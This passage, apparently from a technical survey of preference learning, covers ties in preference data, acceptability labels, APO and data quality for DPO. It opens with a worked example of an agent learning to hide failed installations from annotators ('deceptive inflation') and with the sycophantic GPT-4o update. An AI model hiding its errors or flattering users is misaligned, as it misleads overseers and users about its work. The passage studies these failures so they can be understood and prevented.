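The hidden failure looks 3.4 points better than the other failure, so the annotator prefers it 97% of the time. An annotator who saw everything would prefer it only 12% of the time. Other annotators with the same log and beliefs would make the same choice, so the label would look reliable.

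Training on these labels would teach the agent to hide its errors. If the installation works half the time, the agent's three strategies compare as follows:

| Strategy | True average value | Average value to the annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Never try | 0 | −0.6 |
| Try, and show errors | ½ × 6 + ½ × (−4) = 1 | 1 |
| Try, and hide errors | ½ × 6 + ½ × (−6) = 0 | ½ × 6 + ½ × (−0.6) = 2.7 |

Hiding errors still earns the most reward unless the annotator thinks at least two-thirds of such logs hide a failure. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, where a policy looks better than the truly best one by making the annotator overestimate it more.

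A suspicious annotator can cause a different problem. In another example, a successful installation normally leaves nothing in the log, so the annotator may suspect that the agent did nothing. The agent then learns to produce long logs that the annotator would rather not read. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, which means giving up some real performance to avoid looking worse than one is. They prove that when what happened fully determines what the annotator sees, a policy that is optimal according to the annotator's labels but not actually optimal must show at least one of these two problems. The result applies to both DPO and RLHF.

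A developer who knew exactly what the annotator believed could try to correct for it, but some values might still be impossible to identify. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was set to hide errors. Suppose the annotator thinks that it was in 20% of these cases. The labels can then reveal only the average value of a success, here 6, and many pairs of values give that average:

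| Value of success with errors hidden | Value of success with errors shown | Average to the annotator | Truly best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 6 = 6 | Show errors |
| 26 | 1 | 0.2 × 26 + 0.8 × 1 = 6 | Hide errors |

A developer couldn't determine which row is true from the labels alone, even with an unlimited number of them, just as they couldn't detect a constant added to every score. Unlike the constant, however, which row is true changes the best strategy. The developer can still use common sense to rule out the bottom row.

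Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four small simulations. Ordinary RLHF never found the best action, while the corrected version found it in three. They attributed one of those successes to luck, because the labels had not determined the relevant values. The correction also needs the annotator's exact beliefs, which no developer would have.

The model may be too pessimistic in assuming that the annotator never learns how the agent behaves. An annotator who knew that this agent always tries to install CUDA and hides its errors would recognize that a log without CUDA meant the installation had failed. The log's value would then drop to −6, and hiding errors would no longer look better than it is.

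### The GPT-4o update

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on people's approval can reward misleading behaviour, and note that this has already happened with feedback from users. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because it had become sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

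The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good. OpenAI also ran A/B tests with a small group of users, and their thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use suggested that they liked the new model. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at this stage, and it released the update based on the users' response.

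OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25. It changed the model's instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the earlier version the next day. By then it had concluded that launching the update was a mistake. Its published rules for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy, so the updated model was worse by those rules despite being popular.

User ratings may not have been the only cause. OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It published no figures separating their effects. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. A user who presses thumbs-up after a flattering reply may be honestly reporting that it was pleasant to read, before knowing whether the advice was good.

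In a later experiment, Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, used different instructions to vary GPT-5.4-mini's sycophancy and had 200 people discuss policy questions with it, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. Users rated the version told to put accuracy before agreement 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the model without special instructions. In a separate test, where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the version told to prioritize accuracy ended up correct 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary one.

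The policy questions had no agreed answer, so the people in the study weren't rewarding false answers. The instructions may also have changed the model's tone, and people may have disliked that more than being contradicted. Users rated a version told to agree with almost everything no higher than the ordinary model, and that version was correct only 8.7% of the time under pressure.

### Better essays, lower ratings

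People can also undervalue help that improves their work. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research study, 297 people each wrote two professional briefs with GPT-5.3. For the first brief, about half used a version that prompted them to plan before it wrote a draft, with questions about the reader and the brief's purpose, then choices about its structure and the issues to cover. The others used an ordinary chat window beside the document.

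The planning group wrote somewhat better briefs. An AI judge, which saw the text without formatting, scored them 0.09 points higher on a four-point scale. Human raters who read 107 of the briefs from both rounds gave the group a larger advantage, about 0.44 points on the first brief and 0.43 on the second. These raters saw the original layout, which may have raised the planning group's scores because that group used more headings. No one had the planning tool for the second brief, but people who had used it earlier still did slightly better.

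Yet the planning group rated the AI 0.34 points less helpful on a five-point scale, felt less in control, and found the work more demanding. A developer who trained on such ratings could teach an assistant to skip the planning questions.

The ratings were not necessarily mistaken. The planning group spent about 28 minutes on the first brief and the others spent about 16, and someone could reasonably think that a small improvement wasn't worth the extra time. The low ratings are misleading only if the developer treats them as a measure of the briefs' quality. Each person also rated only the version they had used, so the study doesn't show which one people would choose after trying both and seeing the results.

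### Can AI help annotators judge better?

If annotators miss errors because they lack time or information, another model might help find them. But replacing the annotator with a model can introduce a different bias. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), models that received feedback on their responses made more improvements to the content, but an AI judge comparing the responses favoured changes of style.

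In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested several kinds of help for people checking whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. They compared people's verdicts with high-quality labels for 1,918 sentences. Individual people were right 75.1% of the time, majority votes 80.6%, and an AI fact-checker with a search engine 87.7%.

People were more accurate than the fact-checker on the 280 sentences where it was least confident (71.3% against 60.5%). Using their majority vote for those sentences and the fact-checker for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

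The researchers then gave people different parts of the fact-checker's work on these 280 sentences. Search results with selected quotations raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. Most fuller kinds of help brought no clear overall gain, because they helped when the fact-checker was right and did harm when it was wrong:

| What people saw | Accuracy when the fact-checker was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
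|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with its reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |

Adding a confidence score did not stop people from relying too much on the verdict, even though the scores were fairly accurate and the screen displayed a warning that the verdict could be wrong. Showing people two opposing arguments avoided over-reliance but did not improve accuracy either. Jain and colleagues describe the results of earlier work on AI critics as similarly mixed. CriticGPT, a model that points out errors, did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

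When people were given quotations, their majority votes on the 280 sentences were right 84.5% of the time, compared with 75.1% for their individual judgements. Voting helped here because most people were right more often than wrong. Combining these votes with the fact-checker's verdicts on the other sentences brought overall accuracy to 91.3%. Some of the gain over 89.3% may have come from practice, since people from the earlier rounds could take part again.

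In a later round, individual annotators working without help were more accurate, rising from 75.1% to 82.7% across all the sentences. Quotations no longer made a clear difference on the 280 hard sentences, and showing annotators the fact-checker's full reasoning, verdicts and confidence made them less accurate than working alone. A developer would therefore have to keep testing whether the help improves accuracy as annotators gain experience.

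These sentences were ordinary Gemini output, and the fact-checker could search the web for information that people lacked. But a web search wouldn't reveal the failed CUDA installation, because the agent had discarded the error message. The annotator would need a record that the agent couldn't edit, or a way to check whether CUDA was installed.

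## Ties, several good answers and pairs with no good answer

Sometimes neither response is better, so even an accurate annotator with plenty of time can't name a winner. If the form has no option for a tie, the annotator still has to pick a response, and the dataset records an ordinary preference pair.

Sometimes the two responses are equally good. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a version of UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored responses from other models. A user asks what Ninette de Valois did professionally, and both responses say she was a dancer and choreographer who founded the Royal Ballet. GPT-4 gave each an 8.5, but the dataset lists one as the winner and the other as the loser.

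Two responses can also be acceptable for different reasons. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of when Malaysia became independent. The answer could be 1957, when Malaya gained independence, or 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia.

Both responses may also be bad. For example, two descriptions of a clock tower gave the time as 11:50 and 11:20 when it was 15:26.

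A forced choice gives all these pairs the same kind of label, and training favours the winner over the loser in each. The ballet pair teaches the model little more than a preference about wording. The Malaysian pair teaches it to avoid a good answer, and the clock tower pair teaches it to prefer one wrong time to another.

### How often nobody wins

Guo and colleagues found that 29.4% of the comparisons in one public release from Chatbot Arena were ties. In UltraFeedback, 17.0% of 383,000 pairs had identical scores. In the version with winners and losers, which developers often use for DPO, 12.1% of pairs had identical scores.

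A judge can give two responses the same score even when it can tell which is better. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports that about 67% of pairs tied when GPT-5 scored responses one at a time from 0 to 100, but only 3.9% tied when it compared them directly. Many of the pairs with tied scores did contain a better response. When the reference standard preferred one, direct comparison picked it 78.5% of the time. Some of UltraFeedback's ties may therefore come from coarse scoring.

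Model judges can also call too few ties. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 called a tie on only 4.25% of single-turn queries, even though ties included cases where both responses were poor.

Chatbot Arena has separate buttons for "tie" and "both are bad". In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) found that 18.7% of 1.8 million votes were "tie" and 17.0% were "both are bad", so more than a third had no winner. If a dataset combines the two labels, its users can't tell which of these votes rejected both responses.

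*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) reports that ties were more common when two Arena models were about equally good. The median tie rate was 11.4% among pairs with at least 200 votes for a winner, and 21.1% among those where neither model won more than 60% of these votes.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, found almost no link between ties and the difference in two models' overall ratings. Ties were 37% more likely on questions that GPT-4.1 judged very easy and 35% more likely on those it judged highly objective. The ratings predicted later results slightly better when the rating system ignored ties than when it treated them as evidence that the models were equal.

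These findings are compatible because Lee used the direct record between two models, while Tang and colleagues used ratings based on results against all opponents. Neither measured how close the two responses were, which matters more for training than which models wrote them. A weak model and a strong one can both name the capital of France, and two equally strong models can write very different poems.

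### Two formulas for ties

The Bradley–Terry model does not allow for ties, because its two win probabilities always add up to 1. Statisticians had extended it to include ties by 1970, and *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) applied two of these extensions to DPO.

Rao and Kupper reasoned in 1967 that judges can't perceive very small differences. In their model, a response wins only if its lead, as the judge perceives it, exceeds a threshold of $\log \nu$:

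$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + \nu e^{r_2}} \qquad\qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{(\nu^2 - 1)\,e^{r_1} e^{r_2}}{(e^{r_1} + \nu e^{r_2})(\nu e^{r_1} + e^{r_2})}$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the scores of the two responses, and $\nu \geq 1$ sets how common ties are.

Davidson's 1970 model keeps the odds between the two possible winners the same as in the Bradley–Terry model. It makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities:

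$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2} + 2\gamma\, e^{(r_1 + r_2)/2}} \qquad\qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{2\gamma\, e^{(r_1 + r_2)/2}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2} + 2\gamma\, e^{(r_1 + r_2)/2}}$$

The parameter $\gamma \geq 0$ again controls how common ties are. Setting $\nu = 1$ or $\gamma = 0$ removes ties and gives the Bradley–Terry model.

Chen, Yang and colleagues chose $\nu = 3$ and $\gamma = 1$, so that equally good responses tie half the time. Suppose $y_1$ scores 2 and $y_2$ scores 0. Since $e^2 \approx 7.39$, the Rao–Kupper probability that $y_1$ wins is $7.39/(7.39 + 3)$, or about 71%. The Davidson probability is $7.39/(7.39 + 1 + 2 \times 2.72)$, or about 53%.

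| Model | $y_1$ wins | Tie | $y_2$ wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 88.1% | not possible | 11.9% |
| Rao–Kupper, $\nu = 3$ | 71.1% | 24.6% | 4.3% |
| Davidson, $\gamma = 1$ | 53.4% | 39.3% | 7.2% |

Ties become rarer as the gap grows. At a gap of 5, the Rao–Kupper model predicts a tie 1.8% of the time and the Davidson model 14.0%.

A developer who ignores ties and fits the ordinary Bradley–Terry model can get the gap wrong. The next table shows the gap the developer would infer from unlimited votes on this pair when the true gap is 2.

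| What happens to the ties | Votes follow Rao–Kupper | Votes follow Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| The developer discards them | 2.80 | 2.00 |
| Annotators have to choose, and toss a coin | 1.61 | 1.00 |

Discarding ties is harmless under the Davidson model because it leaves the odds between the two responses unchanged. Under the Rao–Kupper model, it makes the better response look stronger than it is, because $y_1$ wins about 16 times as often as $y_2$. Breaking ties by coin toss shrinks the gap under either model, because it gives the worse response half of the ties.

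Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, prove this shrinkage for the Rao–Kupper model in general. The inferred gap falls short of the true one by up to $\log\frac{1+\nu^2}{2\nu}$, which is about 0.51 when $\nu = 3$. Their proof assumes that annotators who see a tie choose at random. If annotators tend to choose the longer response instead, a reward model could learn to favor length.

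### Two excellent responses or two useless ones

Neither formula distinguishes two excellent responses from two useless ones. As in the Bradley–Terry model, adding the same constant to both scores leaves every probability unchanged. With the settings above, two responses that both score 9 tie half the time, and so do two that both score 1.

Guo and colleagues point out that DPO needs this property because the term $Z(x)$ would not cancel without it. DPO can therefore learn from a tie that two responses are about equally good, but not whether either is good enough. How good the responses are can matter in practice. *AIR* (2025) reports that pairs with scores like 9 and 7 made better training data than pairs with scores like 3 and 1.

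The formulas may also be too simple because they use the same tie parameter for every pair of models. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, fitted both formulas to 1.37 million Arena comparisons, 20.4% of which were ties, and the errors on ties exceeded 10%. Letting the parameter vary between pairs reduced the errors by two orders of magnitude. This fits with Tang and colleagues' finding that ties depend on more than how close two models' ratings are.

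### Training on ties

If a tied pair has a recorded winner, ordinary DPO always pushes that response up relative to the other, even when the policy already treats them as equal. A loss based on either tie formula instead pushes the difference between the two rewards towards zero and stops there. The policy then keeps the same odds between the two responses as the reference policy. This is sensible for two good answers, but for two useless ones it does not train the model to avoid either.

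Chen, Yang and colleagues tested this on translation and summarisation. For translation, they had a model produce 32 versions of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic quality measure. They used the best and worst versions as a clear pair and the two with the closest scores as a tied pair. For summaries, they used DPO itself to find the pairs with the smallest gaps.

Adding the tied pairs made ordinary DPO worse at nearly every level of drift from the reference policy. With the tied pairs included, models trained with the Rao–Kupper and Davidson losses reached about the same peak performance as DPO trained on clear pairs alone, and they drifted less.

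The losses also helped the models recognise ties. Chen, Yang and colleagues used each trained policy's rewards to classify new Chinese–English translation pairs as clear or tied, with the following results under the Rao–Kupper formula and $\beta = 0.1$:

| Training | Correct on clear pairs | Correct on tied pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on clear pairs | 87.1% | 33.1% | 60.1% |
| DPO on clear and tied pairs | 72.0% | 62.1% | 67.0% |
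| Rao–Kupper loss on clear and tied pairs | 74.5% | 71.7% | 73.1% |

A model trained with DPO on clear pairs only often assigned very different rewards to two translations of nearly equal quality. Its reward gap on tied pairs averaged 0.7, but the standard deviation was 13.2, compared with 1.3 for the Rao–Kupper version of DPO.

Guo and colleagues used the Rao–Kupper formula in a method they call TODO. They trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback and on human votes from Chatbot Arena, and compared TODO with DPO, KTO and SimPO. The table shows how often each model identified the preferred response in a test set.

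| Training data | DPO | KTO | SimPO | TODO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, no ties | 76.40% | 73.80% | 77.80% | 77.20% |
| UltraFeedback, 20% ties | 75.00% | 74.27% | 76.35% | 76.40% |
| Arena, no ties | 77.47% | 74.80% | 76.27% | 76.80% |
| Arena, 17% ties | 76.33% | 74.80% | 76.33% | 78.47% |

Ties helped TODO on the Arena data, where people had declared them, but not on UltraFeedback, where a tie meant that GPT-4 had given both responses the same score. The UltraFeedback training sets were all the same size, so each tie replaced a clear preference.

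The differences between DPO and TODO are small, and other results suggest that chance plays a large part in them. Across six standard benchmarks, Mistral trained with ordinary DPO averaged 66.2% with no ties, 70.8% with 20% ties and 65.6% with 30%. These changes are larger than most of the differences between the two methods.

Using simulated data with known true rewards, Liu, Ge and Zhu found that a reward model that took ties into account estimated the gaps between rewards more accurately than one trained on forced choices. Its advantage grew as ties became more common.

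Liu, Ge and Zhu also proposed a correction for datasets without tie labels, which undoes the shrinkage caused by annotators choosing at random between tied answers. On HH-RLHF, it raised the accuracy of a very small model trained with DPO from 53.3% to 60.4%. A larger model trained with the correction beat ordinary DPO in 55.8% of decided comparisons when Llama 3 was the judge and 53.7% when Qwen2 was. But the correction requires a value for $\nu$, which can't be inferred from forced choices. They tried 2, 5 and 10 and kept 5 because it gave the best test accuracy.

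Collecting tie labels from people was too expensive for one study, which instead used Llama 3 and Qwen2 to judge whether the responses in each HH-RLHF pair were equally good. Among more than 160,000 pairs, Llama 3 found 847 ties (about 0.5%) and Qwen2 found 3,553 (about 2%). Both rates are far below those at which people declare ties on Chatbot Arena. The choice of judge can therefore largely determine whether a dataset contains ties at all.

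### Hidden consensus in Malaysia

A tie option doesn't show whether several responses are acceptable, because an annotator may find two responses acceptable and still prefer one. Chua and colleagues therefore asked people to judge each response separately. They chose Malaysia because its ethnic, religious and regional diversity gives people different but legitimate grounds for accepting an answer.

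They collected discussions from Malaysian forums, social media and podcasts, and used a language model to turn recurring topics into prompts. The prompts deliberately concerned questions of value, such as which language a private company should use or how to show solidarity with Gaza at work. Three language models then each wrote a response to each prompt. The researchers wanted one response to agree, one to disagree and one to take a balanced view, but the models didn't always do this.

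The final data came from 20 participants with Malay, Chinese, Indian and East Malaysian indigenous backgrounds. Three randomly assigned participants judged each of 107 prompts. They marked every response as acceptable or not in the Malaysian context and briefly explained why. The instructions said that there was no single correct answer and that participants could accept any number of responses, including none.

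| Responses accepted by at least two of the three participants | Prompts |
|---|---|
| Two or three | 85 (79.4%) |
| One | 21 (19.6%) |
| None | 1 (0.9%) |

Individual participants also often accepted more than one response. In 321 judgements of a full set of three responses, they accepted all three 85 times, two 140 times, one 90 times and none 6 times.

Chua and colleagues use the term "hidden consensus" for the other responses that most participants accepted, because a method that keeps only the most accepted response would discard them. For example, all three participants accepted practical advice about using Malay in a private company, and two also accepted a response that explained the tension between national identity and business practice.

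Keeping one winner per prompt also changed which responses looked popular. Response A won on 57 prompts, B on 36 and C on 14, but they had majority support on 79, 80 and 73 prompts respectively. At least two responses tied for first place on 44 prompts, so part of A's lead may come from how the researchers broke ties.

Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or 65%. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 86 prompts would have had at least two responses with majority support, nearly the same as the 85 observed. The count therefore shows that people often found several responses acceptable, but not that they agreed on which ones. The written explanations are better evidence that participants had real reasons for their judgments, though Chua and colleagues present only a few examples.

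Twenty people can't represent Malaysia, and three judgements per prompt give only a rough idea of majority opinion. The result doesn't extend to questions with checkable answers, since the researchers chose topics on which reasonable people disagree. Participants never ranked the responses, so someone who accepted two might still have strongly preferred one.

### What an acceptability judgement adds

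An acceptability judgement compares a response with a standard instead of with another response. If an annotator prefers response B to response A and also judges each one, the same ranking label can have three meanings:

| B acceptable? | A acceptable? | What the developer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Either response would do, though B is better |
| Yes | No | B meets the standard and A does not |
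| No | No | B is better, but the candidate set contains no acceptable answer |

With a longer ranking, the annotator in effect draws a line between the acceptable responses and the rest. If the order is B, D, A, C, the line could fall in any of five places, including above B if none is acceptable. The line plays the same role as the response known to be worth exactly 5 in the earlier example.

The line between acceptable and unacceptable responses still doesn't show how far apart two acceptable responses are, or whether the set includes the best answer. Annotators can also accept a wrong response, as many of Wen and colleagues' evaluators did.

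If the annotator rejects every response, the developer knows not to treat the winner as a good example. For the clock tower, rejecting both descriptions would show that neither 11:50 nor 11:20 was good enough, although it would not supply the correct time. Some datasets allow this. The guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), for example, include the option "neither response is valid" for pairs with egregious faults.

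The standard can shift over time, though. Chen, Zheng and Zhu describe a voter with a threshold $r$ who sees two answers of quality $q_a$ and $q_b$. The voter rejects both when

$$\max(q_a, q_b) < r$$

If people come to expect more, $r$ rises and they reject answers they would once have accepted. To test this, Chen, Zheng and Zhu studied 1.26 million Arena votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on models whose versions had not changed. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs received many votes in both 2023 and 2024, and the share rose for all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average.

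The order of the models was much more stable than the share of "both are bad" votes. During 2024, that share rose by 1.91 points a month, while the stronger model's share of the votes that named a winner showed no trend.

The rise was still 1.30 points a month on easy English prompts, so harder questions probably don't fully explain it. It also appeared among voters the researchers could follow for at least a month, so new users with higher standards weren't the only cause. But the researchers identified voters by network address, which several people may share, and they had no prompts or responses to read, so they couldn't rule out every change in what people asked. Nor could they tell whether voters had raised their standards or become better at noticing faults.

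An "unacceptable" label from 2024 may therefore describe a response that the same person would have accepted in 2023. Developers can correct for this by having annotators keep judging some responses from unchanged models. Chen, Zheng and Zhu estimated each month's shift from the other models' results and subtracted it, which reduced the average rise for a model from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

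## What training does with a winner of unknown quality

Without an acceptability judgement, training treats a winner that narrowly beat a bad rival the same as an excellent one.

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the winners in a dataset tend to score 8 out of 10 and the losers 6, but the model being trained already scores 9. Every label is correct, yet the model could get worse if training makes it write more responses like the winners. This can easily happen when training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, because about 80% of the dataset's winners came from models that ranked below it on Chatbot Arena.

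### Three ways to lower the same loss

The DPO loss on a pair depends only on how much the winner's probability has grown relative to the loser's, so the loss can decrease even when both probabilities decrease.

Suppose 10% of the model's responses are like the winner and 10% are like the loser. The rest score 9.5 on average, so the overall average is 9. The table shows three ways to make the winner four times as likely as the loser. With $\beta = 0.1$, each lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.63.

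| What training does | Winner (scores 8) | Loser (scores 6) | Other responses (score 9.5) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% | 10% | 80% | 9.0 |
| Moves them apart | 20% | 5% | 75% | 9.0 |
| Raises both | 60% | 15% | 25% | 8.1 |
| Lowers both | 5% | 1.25% | 93.75% | 9.4 |

Raising the probability of both the winner and the loser does the most damage because they replace better responses. When the winner's probability rises and the loser's falls, the average hardly changes, but only because the fall offsets the rise. If the winner rose to 20% and the loser stayed at 10%, the average would drop to 8.85.

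Each DPO update pushes the winner's probability up and the loser's down, but both can fall because the two responses share the model's parameters. If they use similar words, pushing the loser down can drag the winner down with it. Researchers call a fall in the winner's probability "likelihood displacement". *DPO-Shift* (2025) links it to pairs with similar meanings and finds that it also occurs on test prompts. In experiments for *Surgical Post-Training* (2026), the winners' rewards no longer grew steadily late in DPO training, while the losers' rewards fell drastically.

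Lowering the probability of both the winner and the loser looks best in the table because the table assumes that the lost probability goes to the model's other responses in proportion to their existing probabilities. Real training may distribute it differently. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) describes tests with one-token responses in which the winner and the loser had similar meanings. The tokens that gained the most probability often meant the opposite of the winner. The paper adds that displacement isn't always a problem. If a model already scores 9, the developer may want the winner to become less likely.

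A policy can reach a low loss and still give the loser a higher probability than the winner. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) shows that this can happen when the reference policy favoured the loser. If the loser was nine times as likely as the winner at the start, a fourfold relative gain for the winner still leaves the loser more than twice as likely.

### Choosing a direction for the winner

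D'Oosterlinck and colleagues propose that developers choose which way the winner should move. Their method, Anchored Preference Optimization (APO), uses the same quantity as DPO,

$$\hat r(y) = \beta \log \rho_\theta(x, y)$$

which is zero at the start of training, positive for responses that have become more likely and negative for those that have become less likely. The method has two main versions:

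$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma\big(\hat r(y_w)\big) + \sigma\big(\hat r(y_l)\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{down}} = \sigma\big(\hat r(y_w)\big) - \sigma\big(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l)\big)$$

APO-zero raises the winner's probability and lowers the loser's. This suits a dataset whose winners are better than the model's usual responses.

APO-down lowers the probability of both the winner and the loser, and lowers the loser's more. Its first term pushes the winner down, while its second pushes the winner up relative to the loser. These two pushes on the winner cancel exactly at the start of training, but once the loser has fallen, the upward push weakens and the winner starts to fall too. APO-down suits winners that are worse than the model's usual responses, as in the example with scores of 8, 6 and 9.

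In both versions, each push is strongest when the quantity inside its $\sigma$ is zero and weakens as that quantity moves away from zero. This limits how far one pair can move the model.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested the idea by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on four datasets built from the same 32,000 prompts. One used UltraFeedback's existing responses. Another used two responses from Llama, with GPT-4-turbo picking the winner. In the other two, Llama's response always lost, either to GPT-4-turbo's revision of it or to a stronger model's separate answer. They also tried supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate the winners, and KTO-pair, another objective that raises the winner's probability.

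The table shows the change in accuracy on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. Llama started at 41.45%.

| Winner and loser | DPO | KTO-pair | APO-zero | APO-down | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback responses | +1.10 | −1.00 | +0.80 | **+2.70** | −1.95 |
| Two Llama responses | +4.00 | +2.45 | **+4.65** | +3.65 | +0.65 |
| Revision over original | +0.55 | +2.15 | **+7.65** | −1.05 | +0.65 |
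| Stronger model over Llama | −5.00 | −1.20 | −1.70 | −6.50 | **+2.45** |

The first three rows fit the theory. APO-down worked best when most winners came from weaker models, and APO-zero worked best when the winners were better than Llama's usual responses. When trained on the same revisions, the two versions of APO scored almost nine points apart. DPO was never the best method. On held-out pairs, its rewards rose early in training, like APO-zero's, and then fell, like APO-down's.

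These figures come from the best of 18 checkpoints, which makes every method look better. Averaged over all the checkpoints, APO-down was the only method that improved on the original model with UltraFeedback, by 0.64 points. It also beat APO-zero on Llama's own pairs, with a gain of 1.60 points against 0.02, so the theory's success there depends on whether one uses the best checkpoint or the average. On a later version of the benchmark, the best checkpoints on UltraFeedback were almost level, at 4.80 for APO-down and 4.65 for APO-zero.

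The bottom row of the table is harder to explain by winner quality. The winners came from a stronger model, yet every method that used the losers did harm at every checkpoint on this version of the benchmark, so a good winner evidently isn't enough to prevent this.

To use APO, a developer also has to know whether the winners are better than the model's own outputs, and the labels don't contain that information. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest scoring each pair with an existing reward model and using the score to choose the version of APO for that pair, but they didn't test this.

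### Does the winner have to be good?

If training only copied winners, developers could improve a model only with winners better than its own responses. Four studies of DPO data offer evidence on whether such winners are necessary, and their conclusions seem to conflict.

*AIR* found that preference pairs with higher-scoring winners produced better models. Its experiments trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model, on sets of 30,000 pairs. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored the responses from 0 to 9, and the researchers grouped pairs by the winner's score while keeping the distribution of score gaps between winner and loser the same. The model trained on pairs whose winner scored at least 8 did 9.35 points better on average than the model trained on pairs whose winner scored 6 or less. On Arena-Hard, where a language model judges answers to difficult requests, the difference was 17.1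 points.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, reached a similar conclusion with the same starting model. They sorted five responses to each prompt by quality and varied the winner and the loser separately. With UltraFeedback prompts and the worst response as the loser, improving the winner from "low" to "best" raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 25.8% to 36.5%. When they kept the best response as the winner and varied the loser, the win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5%.

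A better winner also widens the gap, so Pan and colleagues separated the two effects:

| What changed | What stayed the same | Change in AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Better winners | Large gap (about 3.5) | 24.3% → 33.0% |
| Better winners | Small gap (about 1.4) | 21.3% → 28.4% |
| Wider gap | The better winners from the large-gap set | 31.6% → 33.0% |
| Wider gap | The better winners from the small-gap set | 28.4% → 29.2% |

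Raising the quality of the winners added 7.1 to 8.7 points, while choosing worse losers for the same winners added only 0.8 to 1.4.

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, found a much smaller effect of absolute quality. They trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on 2,000 pairs of either high-scoring or low-scoring responses. Llama's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 2.68% with the high-scoring pairs and 2.88% with the low-scoring pairs. Mistral's was 4.20% with the high-scoring pairs and 3.27% with the low-scoring pairs. They conclude that absolute quality has a slight positive effect, much weaker than the effect of the gap between the responses.

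In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) present the strongest case that good winners aren't necessary. They started with the published Tülu 3 recipe, in which GPT-4o picks winners from several strong models' responses. That judging costs about \$10,000. They replaced every winner with a response from Qwen 2.5 3B and every loser with one from the smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The larger model's response always won, so no judging was needed.

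By GPT-4o's scores, the new winners averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 4.44 in the original data. The resulting model was just as good:

| Model | Average over 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, source of the losers | 45.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, source of the winners | 57.5 |
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT, before preference training | 57.2 |
| The same, after the original Tülu 3 pairs | 63.0 |
| The same, after Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |

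The trained model ended up almost six points better than the source of its winners. The 1.5B model was 11.4 points worse than the model being trained, but its winners, paired with losers from a 0.5B model, still raised the average from 57.2 to 59.3.

Geng and colleagues also removed from UltraFeedback all responses by models about as good as Llama-3.2-3B or better. Training Llama-3.1-8B to imitate the remaining winners with SFT reduced its average from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it slightly, to 64.5. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) found a similar contrast on reasoning tasks. *Olmo 3* (2025) adopted the pairwise approach, pairing responses that no longer helped as examples to imitate with even worse ones.

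### What could explain the conflict

The studies used different responses, scorers and gaps:

| Study | Model trained | Source of responses | Scorer | Gap between winner and loser |
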